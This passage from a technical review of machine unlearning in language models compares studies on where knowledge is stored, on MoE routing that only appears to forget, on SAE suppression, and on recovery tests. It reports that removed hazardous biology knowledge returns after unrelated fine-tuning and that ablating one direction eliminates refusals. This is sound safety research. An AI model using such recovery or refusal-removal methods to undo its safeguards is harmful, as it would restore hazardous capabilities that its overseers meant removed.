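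This objection applies less to selective pruning and Monet's masks than to RMU, because deleting a unit only removes what it contributed. The results may still mislead if later layers respond badly to the loss. The objection applies more to clamping than to deletion, because clamping also adds something.

### Looking up a fact and reading it out

Location seems to matter more in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which also used fine-tuning. The paper builds on earlier evidence that models recall a fact in two stages. When a prompt names an athlete, early feed-forward layers add information about the athlete's sport to the representation of the name. Later parts of the model extract that information and turn it into an answer.

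Methods such as causal tracing score a component by its effect on the answer, so they tend to pick out components in the extraction stage. To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. The classifiers improved sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The team retrained only the feed-forward blocks in those layers.

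In one test, the models had to forget which sport basketball players play but retain which sports other athletes play. The team trained them on prompts of the form "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of" and then also tested them with multiple-choice questions.

| Components retrained | Forgotten athletes, training prompt (%) | Forgotten athletes, multiple choice (%) | Other athletes (%) | MMLU (%) |
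|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Unlearning looks perfect on the training prompt when the location is chosen by attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing. But the model can still identify most of the basketball players in multiple-choice questions. This makes sense if the training broke one route from the knowledge to the answer and left the others open. The same problem may explain why Lee and colleagues found no benefit from choosing the right location, since their word-for-word measure uses the forget questions and would miss knowledge that another format brings out.

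The advantage of fact lookup over using no location is less clear. The multiple-choice test seems to offer four sports, so guessing would score 25%. Both 11.0% and 19.6% are below that, which means the models were avoiding the right answer. Gabe M's formula would even give fact lookup a lower strength score, 0.44 against 0.78.

The random control is also weaker evidence than it looks. Training random components caused hardly any forgetting, whereas Lee and colleagues' random vectors worked as well as any others. But Guo and colleagues trained the random components with settings they had tuned for causal tracing, and they report that the best learning rate depends heavily on which components are trained. A better-tuned random control might have produced much more forgetting.

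A separate editing test gives stronger evidence that location matters. The team gave 16 or 64 athletes a false sport and checked whether the models used it in multiple-choice questions. Fact lookup did better than every other choice of components, including random feed-forward blocks trained with the same settings, and led by more than 40% in the main comparison. But in a relearning test on the same athletes, random components came fairly close to fact lookup.

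Guo and colleagues also tried a method closer to deletion, training a mask that sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Masks on the components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching needed fewer zeros to eliminate the right answer on the training prompt, but only masks on the lookup layers also worked when the question was multiple choice. A mask of about 6 million weights that could fall anywhere in the model removed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads and only 0.1% of those in the lookup layers, which suggests that unconstrained optimisation tends to disrupt the extraction of the answer.

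Even with a mask, optimisation has some freedom to build a suppressing mechanism, because deleting a weight that subtracts 3 from a score has the same effect as adding one that contributes 3. A simpler test would choose the weights by a fixed rule, as selective pruning does, and zero them in both the lookup and extraction stages.

The location is also coarse. The lookup components for a second set of facts contained 1.13 billion weights. The results support the idea that models look up facts at a particular stage of processing, but not that a small set of units holds those facts. They also don't show whether the units are monosemantic.

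### When the router avoids the right experts

Unlearning can also make a mixture-of-experts model only appear to forget, by changing which experts the model uses instead of the knowledge stored in them. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *SEUF*, using two such models and WMDP. They trained the models to predict hazardous text badly, varying which parts could change.

| Model | Part trained | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) |
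|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | None | 41.9 | 59.8 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Routers only | 25.3 | 29.8 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Experts only | 25.4 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | None | 38.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Routers only | 23.8 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Experts only | 26.0 | 34.4 |

Training only the routers lowered WMDP scores to about chance, even though every expert stayed unchanged. MMLU scores also fell heavily, so this is a poor way to unlearn, but it shows that a score can collapse without anything being removed from the experts.

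Freezing the routers doesn't prevent the shift. A router's choice depends on the activations it receives, so changing an expert in one layer can redirect tokens in all later layers. Zhuang and colleagues tracked the experts that each model used on hazardous text and found that these overlapped less and less with the original choices as unlearning went on. The training then damaged the newly chosen experts, which had little to do with the target. This would explain why MMLU scores fell so much.

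Their remedy, SEUF, retrains a single expert and the router that controls it, which together make up 0.06% of the parameters in these models. It picks the expert with the highest average routing weight on the forget text. To keep the router from avoiding that expert, training adds a penalty:

penalty = ‖g − t‖²

where g is the layer's list of routing weights and t is a list with a 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for all the others. The next table shows the effect when RMU does the unlearning, along with a control that applied RMU to a random expert.

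| Method | Qwen WMDP (%) | Qwen MMLU (%) | DeepSeek WMDP (%) | DeepSeek MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| RMU on a random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

The choice of expert mattered in Qwen, where the selected expert removed 98% of the headroom and the random one removed 41%. In DeepSeek, the random expert removed more of the headroom than the selected one, 83% against 72%, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 2.4 points more. On RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, retraining a random expert cut DeepSeek's score from 53.8% to 11.8%. Retraining the selected expert did better, cutting the score to 1.3%, but the random expert also achieved most of the possible reduction.

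Zhuang and colleagues also compared the most active expert from each of several DeepSeek layers, at the same level of forgetting. For five of the seven experts listed, MMLU stayed between 54.4% and 54.9%, but for the two with the lowest routing weights, it dropped to 42.6% and 23.6%. All seven could make the model forget, so the choice of expert affected the side effects more than the forgetting. Layer depth could account for some of the difference in MMLU.

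"One expert is enough" is therefore a claim about how little of a model someone has to disturb, and the knowledge could still be spread over many experts. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, report that hazardous text does activate several experts heavily in the Qwen and DeepSeek models. They also noticed that Wikipedia text, the usual retain set, often reaches these experts much less. For a common unlearning objective, the gradient for one expert is

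−p_f × (average forget gradient) + λ × p_r × (average retain gradient)

where p_f and p_r are the shares of forget and retain tokens that the router sends to the expert, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. Suppose an expert receives 40% of forget tokens and 2% of retain tokens. If λ is 1 and the average gradients are about the same size, the pressure to forget is 20 times the pressure to preserve. Raising λ helps this expert, but it also restrains experts that already receive plenty of retain text.

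Xie and colleagues' method, TRACE, uses a standard outlier rule to select experts with a high share of forget tokens. It then gives more weight to the retain tokens that reach those experts. On WMDP, they report 9% better general performance than the strongest rival method at a similar level of forgetting.

Fine-tuning one expert may cause less collateral damage than fine-tuning another because the first stores less general knowledge, or because more of the retain text passes through it and protects it during training. This makes it harder to infer from fine-tuning where knowledge is stored. A fair comparison would first have to equalise the protection from retain text.

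### Random features in a diffusion language model

The same question applies to sparse autoencoder features. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested features against two random controls. They used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over repeated passes instead of generating it from left to right.

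Seo and Kim targeted WMDP's cybersecurity questions. At each of three layers, they selected the 64 features whose average squared activation on cybersecurity text most exceeded that on Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned the model to shrink its activations along those features' directions while training it to preserve other abilities. One control used 64 random features from the same autoencoder, and the other used 64 random directions unrelated to the autoencoder.

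| Directions suppressed | Cyber (%) | Cyber headroom lost | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | None | 64.6 |
| Random directions | 32.4 | 59% | 62.2 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 71% | 61.7 |
| Selected features | 26.8 | 90% | 60.3 |

The last row is not good evidence that the selected features hold most of the model's knowledge of cybersecurity, because the random features used as a control removed almost four fifths as much. The selected features also did more damage elsewhere relative to their effect on cybersecurity, removing 3.8 points of cybersecurity accuracy for each point lost on MMLU, compared with 4.4 for either control. Across a range of suppression strengths, they had no consistent advantage over random directions.

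Seo and Kim also asked the models to answer 100 cybersecurity prompts in writing. Suppressing the selected features in this way left 91 responses empty, and suppressing random directions left 90 empty. A multiple-choice score cannot show that a model has largely stopped writing answers.

With much weaker suppression, selected features did better than random features but about the same as random directions. Selected features lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 41.2%, averaged over three training runs. Random features lowered it to 42.5% with the same MMLU score, and random directions lowered it to 41.1% with an MMLU score 0.1 points lower. In one exploratory run with a newly trained autoencoder, selected features lowered accuracy by at least 3 points more than either control, but the share of valid written answers fell to 40%, compared with 84% or more for the controls.

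Diffusion models also allow a control for timing. The features most associated with cybersecurity changed a lot between early and late passes, so Seo and Kim suppressed a different set at each stage. They then assigned the sets to the wrong stages. Cybersecurity accuracy was only 0.7 points higher with the wrong assignment, which was within the margin of error.

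## Whether the removed knowledge is still there

A model that fails biology questions after a removal may have lost the facts. It may instead still have them but be unable to turn them into an answer, or it may have lost the ability to handle the test, as LLaDA apparently did when it left most of its written answers empty. These explanations predict different results on other tests, and only the first supports the idea that the removed units stored the subject.

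| Why the score fell | Same facts, asked another way | Other subjects, same test format | Role of the removed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is gone | Still wrong | Still right | They stored the knowledge |
| Something blocks its expression | Often right | Still right | They lie on one route from the knowledge to the answer |
| The model can't handle the format | Often right | Wrong too | They help with the test, whatever the subject |

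A model can also store the same knowledge in more than one place. Suppose the best wrong option scores 3, and two groups of units each add 2 to the right option's score. The intact model answers correctly, by 4 to 3. Deleting one group lowers the right option's score to 2, so the model gets the question wrong, which suggests that the deleted group stored the fact. But the other group stores it too and still adds its 2, so any change that adds more than 1 to the right option's score brings the answer back.

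### A French feature that controls writing

In 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* used human languages to test the difference between knowledge and expression. Some SAE features fire on text in one language and hardly at all on text in others. Researchers can find them by comparing translations of the same sentences, which differ in little except the language. The team suppressed a language's features in Google's Gemma 3 and measured how well the model could then produce, comprehend and translate that language. Translation helps separate comprehension from production, because translating French into English requires reading French but not writing it, while translating English into French requires writing it.

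Ablating a single French feature suppressed the model's French writing but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU performance intact. The experiment therefore localised the model's tendency to write in French. If the researchers had tested only the model's writing, they might have concluded that one feature held all its French. The feature fires on French, and removing it stops French writing and spares general knowledge, so it would pass the usual tests for a clean, localised unit.

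The researchers conclude that interventions on SAE features are shallow, meaning that they bias a model's output without changing its knowledge. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one feature. Removing every French feature might damage comprehension too. Also, if the feature acts late in the network, the model may already have extracted the meaning of a French sentence by then. In that case, no removal at that layer could prevent comprehension.

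Other work supports the idea of a switch for the output language. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one feature in one layer of a Gemma model shifted its output between languages with up to 90% success, so the choice of language may depend on one direction in the activations. Knowledge of natural selection probably does not, since the model's answer barely changed when Farrell and colleagues set a biology feature to zero.

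### Separating the language from the content

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found that models determine the output language and the content at different layers. They collected passages that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another. While the model translated in the bad direction, they replaced its activations at the prompt's last token, in one layer, with those from the good direction. As a control, they used activations from a good translation of a different passage.

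In the 34-layer version of Gemma 3, copying activations at layers 15 and 16 made the model switch to English when the good translation was into English. The control worked equally well, so these activations carried the choice of English but nothing about the passage. From layer 17, copying from the matching passage helped more than the control. The change was clearer on multiple-choice reading questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying from the matching question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying from a different question never did much better than chance. The choice of a specific non-English language came later, around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order.

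Qian and Scherrer also found limits to what SAE features reveal. Adding a single direction to the activations reproduced the early switch to English, but no set of SAE features did. Features distinguished related languages in later layers, yet intervening there at the last token did not change the language the model wrote. Suppressing a feature at every token might still have changed it, so this doesn't contradict the French result. But it means a feature can track a language without controlling which language the model writes, at least at the position where a researcher intervenes.

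### Python is more like French than biology is

All the CodeMonet tests asked the model to write programs, so its near-zero Python score doesn't show whether it could still read Python. It wrote a shell script and a C-like program instead, as we would expect if the removal had worked like the French ablation. But Park and colleagues masked tens of thousands of experts rather than one feature, and such a large removal could have damaged reading as well.

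A switch that controls the output language can't explain Monet's losses in biology, because an MMLU answer is a single letter. If the model had lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, its scores in other subjects would have fallen too. So either it lost the knowledge or it can no longer use that knowledge to choose the right letter. Testing in only one format can't show which happened, because in Guo and colleagues' experiment, some models that could no longer complete a sentence with the right sport still picked it from a list.

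Translating the exam is another way to look for remaining routes to the knowledge. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) studied facts that models had learned through fine-tuning in one language, across 174 pairs of languages and scripts. The researchers unlearned the facts in that language, then changed the language of the question, the answer or both. Unlearning blocked fewer than 20% of these alternative routes as fully as the original one. The methods they tested retrain the model, and deleting units instead might transfer better between languages. A researcher could test this by using English text to choose a multilingual model's biology units, deleting them, and then giving the model its biology exam in Spanish.

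### What returns after training on something else

If unlearning has removed a model's knowledge of biology, training the model on mathematics should not bring that knowledge back. A researcher tested this in 2026 on six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-bio, a biology test. The researcher fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and then repeated the test.

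| Unlearning method | WMDP-bio before (%) | WMDP-bio after (%) | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |

All six scores rose, though the researcher's summary mentions only five and describes GradDiff as confounded. GradDiff's MMLU score started at chance and rose by 30 points, so the unlearning had damaged far more than biology, and the mathematics training may mostly have repaired the model's ability to take a test. The researcher also discounted NPO-ILU's rise because that model wrote incoherent text, so its higher score reflected a change in which answer it rated most probable, not a real recovery.

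RMU is the most striking case because it regained 92% of its lost accuracy while its MMLU score fell slightly. It can't have learned virology from school mathematics, so most of the biology was probably still in the weights. The smaller increases are harder to interpret. Choosing the longest option gets 42% of WMDP-bio questions right, so a model that regained only its test-taking habits could score about as well as IDK-AP or NPO-ILU did after the training.

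The researcher also tried to recover the knowledge without training. Unlearning shifts a model's activations on biology text, and the researcher removed the direction of this shift from the activations while the model ran. Accuracy rose from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU and from 34.3% to 57.9% for ILU-RMU. Removing random directions produced no significant recovery, so an arbitrary disturbance would probably not have had the same effect.

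The researcher read the explanations the models wrote for questions they now answered correctly. The reasoning supported the answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the chosen option, was incoherent, or gave no support for it. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern.

As a baseline for those percentages, on questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, the reasoning supported the answer in 63% of cases for RMU and 60% for ILU-RMU. Recovered answers were about two thirds as likely to have supporting reasoning in one model and nearly four fifths as likely in the other. Damage to the models therefore explains much of the bad reasoning. The samples were small, but the multiple-choice scores probably still overstate how much usable biology returned.

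Learned refusal does not explain why the biology knowledge was blocked in ILU-RMU. Removing one direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not bring back any biology knowledge. The researcher could not isolate refusal cleanly in any of the other cases.

### Recovery can follow the form of a sentence

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, asked what kind of unrelated training brings knowledge back. They used TOFU, the questions about invented authors, and had a model forget ten of them. The test was whether the model could again give an author's full name when asked for the author born in a certain city on a certain date. They compared two kinds of further training:

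- One set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. These questions contained the authors' names.
- The other set asked for full names in the same form as the test, but for different authors.

Training on the second set recovered more names with all three unlearning methods tested. At one stage of unlearning, training on the first set recovered nothing even after many steps, although its text included the names the model had to produce. Training on the second set recovered names after a few steps. The unlearning had apparently suppressed answers of the form "The author's full name is …", and training on answers of that form about other authors undid much of the suppression.

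Yoon and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger (2024), who made a model unlearn MMLU's business category and then recovered the knowledge by training it on other subjects, such as chemistry. The exams' shared format helps explain this recovery, even where the subjects share no facts. The format should matter less for Monet's masks, because an expert that handles exam questions in general would count as a generalist and would not be masked.

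Yoon and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier comparisons. In results from a benchmark called BLUR, training on text closer to the forgotten topic restored more knowledge of that topic, but the training sets differed in size, so the model took more training steps on some than on others. Recovery also rose and fell during training. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every set and recorded the peak recovery, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as text on the novels.

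### A model that never learned the class can also "recover"

Recovery scores can suggest that knowledge survived even when there was little to survive. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, found this with image classifiers. They took a model pretrained on a large image collection, trained it to sort pictures into ten classes, and applied 12 unlearning methods to remove one class, such as birds. Then they used a sparse autoencoder to find the bird features and restored them with

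new f = f in unlearned model + 10 × (f in original model − f in unlearned model)

and checked whether the unlearned model recognised birds again. If it did, they counted the knowledge as suppressed instead of deleted.

One of the 12 methods started from the pretrained model and trained it only on the other nine classes. The resulting model recognised none of the birds before the restoration and between 95.7% and 99.6% of them afterwards, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues reason that pretraining had already taught the model what birds look like, which is plausible because the model had seen a vast range of pictures.

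The restoration itself may also have supplied the answer. If a bird feature has a value of 1 in the unlearned model and 3 in the original, the formula sets it to 21, not 3. Like clamping, this pushes the activations far beyond their normal range, but in the opposite direction. It also copies information from the original model, which still recognises the bird. A high score shows that later layers can respond to a strong bird signal, but not that the unlearned model could have produced that signal.

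Either way, the retrained model is the right comparison. SalUn, one of the unlearning methods, scored 63.3%, 72.8% and 96.3% in the three layers tested, lower than the retrained model in every layer. Judged by the absolute scores alone, SalUn had only suppressed the model's knowledge of birds, but it left no more of that knowledge recoverable than in a model never trained on the bird data.

A recovery score of zero can also be misleading. EU-K, a method that resets layers of the network, scored 0% throughout, which Jang and colleagues describe as effective deletion. But if the reset layers come after the restored features, they might just be unable to use those features, and the earlier layers could still represent birds well.

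For language models, the corresponding control is a model trained without the target subject. Give it the same extra training or the same change to its activations, then compute

excess recovery = rise in the unlearned model − rise in the model that never learned the subject

The original model should get the same training, since mathematics practice might improve or damage its biology score directly. Reporting the MMLU score alongside the biology score, as in the Llama experiment, reveals cases like GradDiff.

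### Reading the knowledge from the weights

All these tests infer what a model contains from how it behaves. Kodama and colleagues avoided the problem with two-layer networks so small that a researcher can read what they know from their weights. Each network takes a list of true-or-false inputs and has to recognise a formula such as

(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)

Each bracket is a clause, which stands for a concept. "Positive" neurons have large weights on a clause's inputs and push the network towards "yes" when the whole clause is true. "Negative" neurons push it towards "no" to cancel false alarms when some inputs are on but no clause is complete. One positive neuron can detect more than one clause, which is a simple form of polysemanticity.

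The researchers used three methods to erase a clause. Gradient ascent trains the network to get the clause wrong. The task vector method trains a copy of the network to be better at detecting the clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one, using only examples without the target clause. The researchers tuned each method so that the network stopped detecting the target clause but kept detecting the others.

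They then fine-tuned the erased networks for up to 60 steps and counted a clause as recovered once the network detected it 80% of the time. The table gives the results for formulas whose clauses share no inputs.

| Erasure method | Median steps, training on the target clause | Median steps, training on other clauses only | Runs that never recovered from other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 54% |
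| Task vector | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 17 | None recovered | 100% |

After gradient ascent or the task vector method, training on other clauses often restored the target clause, even though the training data contained no examples of it. Recovery was faster and more frequent when clauses shared inputs. All of the task vector runs recovered, in a median of 6 steps, and so did 83% of the gradient ascent runs.

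The reason is visible in the clause's weights, which Kodama and colleagues compared before and after erasure. They used cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of weights point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated. The distance was at most 0.002 for gradient ascent and 0.017 for the task vector, so the pattern that detects the clause was almost unchanged even though the network had stopped responding to it. This is the clearest case of suppression in these experiments because the surviving knowledge can be seen directly in the weights rather than inferred from a test score.

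The distance for distillation was about 1, which is weaker evidence than it looks. Two networks trained separately on the same formula might differ as much, since nothing makes neuron 3 in one do the job of neuron 3 in the other. Better evidence is that the distilled network started from random weights and saw no examples of the clause. This makes it close to a retrained model, and it provides the baseline that most recovery tests lack. The baseline is imperfect because some of the network's resistance may just be slow learning. It also failed to recover within 60 steps when the training data included the target clause along with all the others.

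Kodama and colleagues also asked whether unrelated training restores a clause by chance or by reversing the erasure. For each neuron and clause, they measured what fraction of the weight change during recovery lay along the same line as the change during erasure. If erasure had changed two weights by −3 and −4, a later change of +0.6 and +0.8 would lie entirely on that line and give a fraction of 1, while +0.8 and −0.6 would give 0. After task vector erasure, the average fraction was above 0.9 for every kind of training data, compared with the roughly 0.4 expected from random changes to four weights.

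The team takes this as evidence that recovery reverses the erasure, but the measure may exaggerate the effect. All the inputs in a clause play the same role, so any training that strengthens or weakens the clause will tend to change their weights by similar amounts. Such changes lie close to one line whatever their cause. The fraction also ignores direction, so it would be 1 if training had continued the erasure. The return of the clause shows that training undid the erasure, but it doesn't explain why.

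None of the three methods deletes neurons, so the results apply more directly to RMU and other retraining methods than to pruning or Monet. A researcher could easily add deletion by removing a clause's positive neurons, then checking what remains elsewhere and which other clauses are damaged. The true overlap is visible in the weights.

### Where the forgotten subject ends

Before any test can show whether knowledge was removed, researchers must decide what the model should have lost. Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain set defines this in practice, because nothing stops the model from losing knowledge the retain set doesn't protect. Forgetting and retention also need different tests. A fact counts as forgotten only if no way of asking gets the model to reveal it, while retention covers everything else the model knows, which no dataset can list.

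The SUITE benchmark uses narrow topics, such as the 1986 Challenger disaster, each with 25 facts. A direct question names the disaster, and the model must give the number of seconds between liftoff and the shuttle's breakup. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds, and the model must name the shuttle. An indirect question refers to "the disaster of January 1986" without naming it. Questions about knowledge the model should retain are divided into 16 levels, ranging from other facts about the shuttle to distant topics.

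The next table shows the results of unlearning the disaster in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with simpler training data, with only direct questions in the forget set. The first three columns of figures give the share of facts the model revealed, and the last two give its accuracy on questions it should still answer.

| Method | Direct (%) | Direct or indirect (%) | Reverse (%) | Other facts about the shuttle (%) | General knowledge (%) |
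|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 100 | 44 | 86 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 84 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 16 | 85 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 64 |

After RMU, the model had lost every tested fact about the shuttle's ordinary history, which it was meant to keep, but it could still identify the disaster from any of the 25 facts. Peleg and colleagues noticed that the model reacted to the capitalised word "Challenger" and ignored the lowercase "challenger". That would explain the whole row, because direct questions and questions about the shuttle's history contain the capitalised word, while reverse and indirect questions do not.

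The reverse scores need some caution. Every reverse question on a topic has the same answer, and few space shuttles have broken apart, so a model might answer correctly with very little knowledge. SUITE also counts a fact as remembered if any one of its rephrasings reveals it. With 45 rephrasings and an independent 5% chance of guessing each correctly, a model would appear to remember 90% of the facts even if it knew none of them. Models that refuse to answer benefit from this rule because they never guess. Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, trains models to refuse. After unlearning four topics in turn, the model revealed only 3% of the facts and kept 38.7% accuracy on the closest retained questions, compared with 44.0% before. This is an unusually precise boundary in the model's behaviour, but refusal training is designed to suppress knowledge rather than remove it.

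Biology is harder to delimit than a list of 25 facts because it overlaps with other subjects. MMLU includes exams in virology, anatomy and medical genetics, and a model that had lost biology should do worse on all three. The drop counts as successful forgetting or collateral damage depending on whether the researcher classifies those exams as biology. Proteins and photosynthesis similarly belong to both biology and chemistry. Removing Monet's biology experts lowered its health score by 1.9 points, but some of the lost knowledge may have been biology that was meant to be removed.

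Training a model without the subject gives a rough idea of how much spillover to expect. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, filtering out biology articles made the model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and environment, while deleting the reserved weights made it much worse at those subjects. But the filtered model could still learn plenty of biology from medical articles, so its small decline is the right amount of spillover only if the biology in those articles was meant to stay.

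Before removing anything, researchers could sort an exam's questions by whether they require the knowledge being removed. For example, a health question about how insulin works requires biology, but one about when a doctor must obtain a patient's consent does not. If the health questions that Monet could no longer answer correctly after losing its biology experts were mostly ones that require biology, the removal did roughly what it should have. If many of them don't require biology, those experts were also used for something else.
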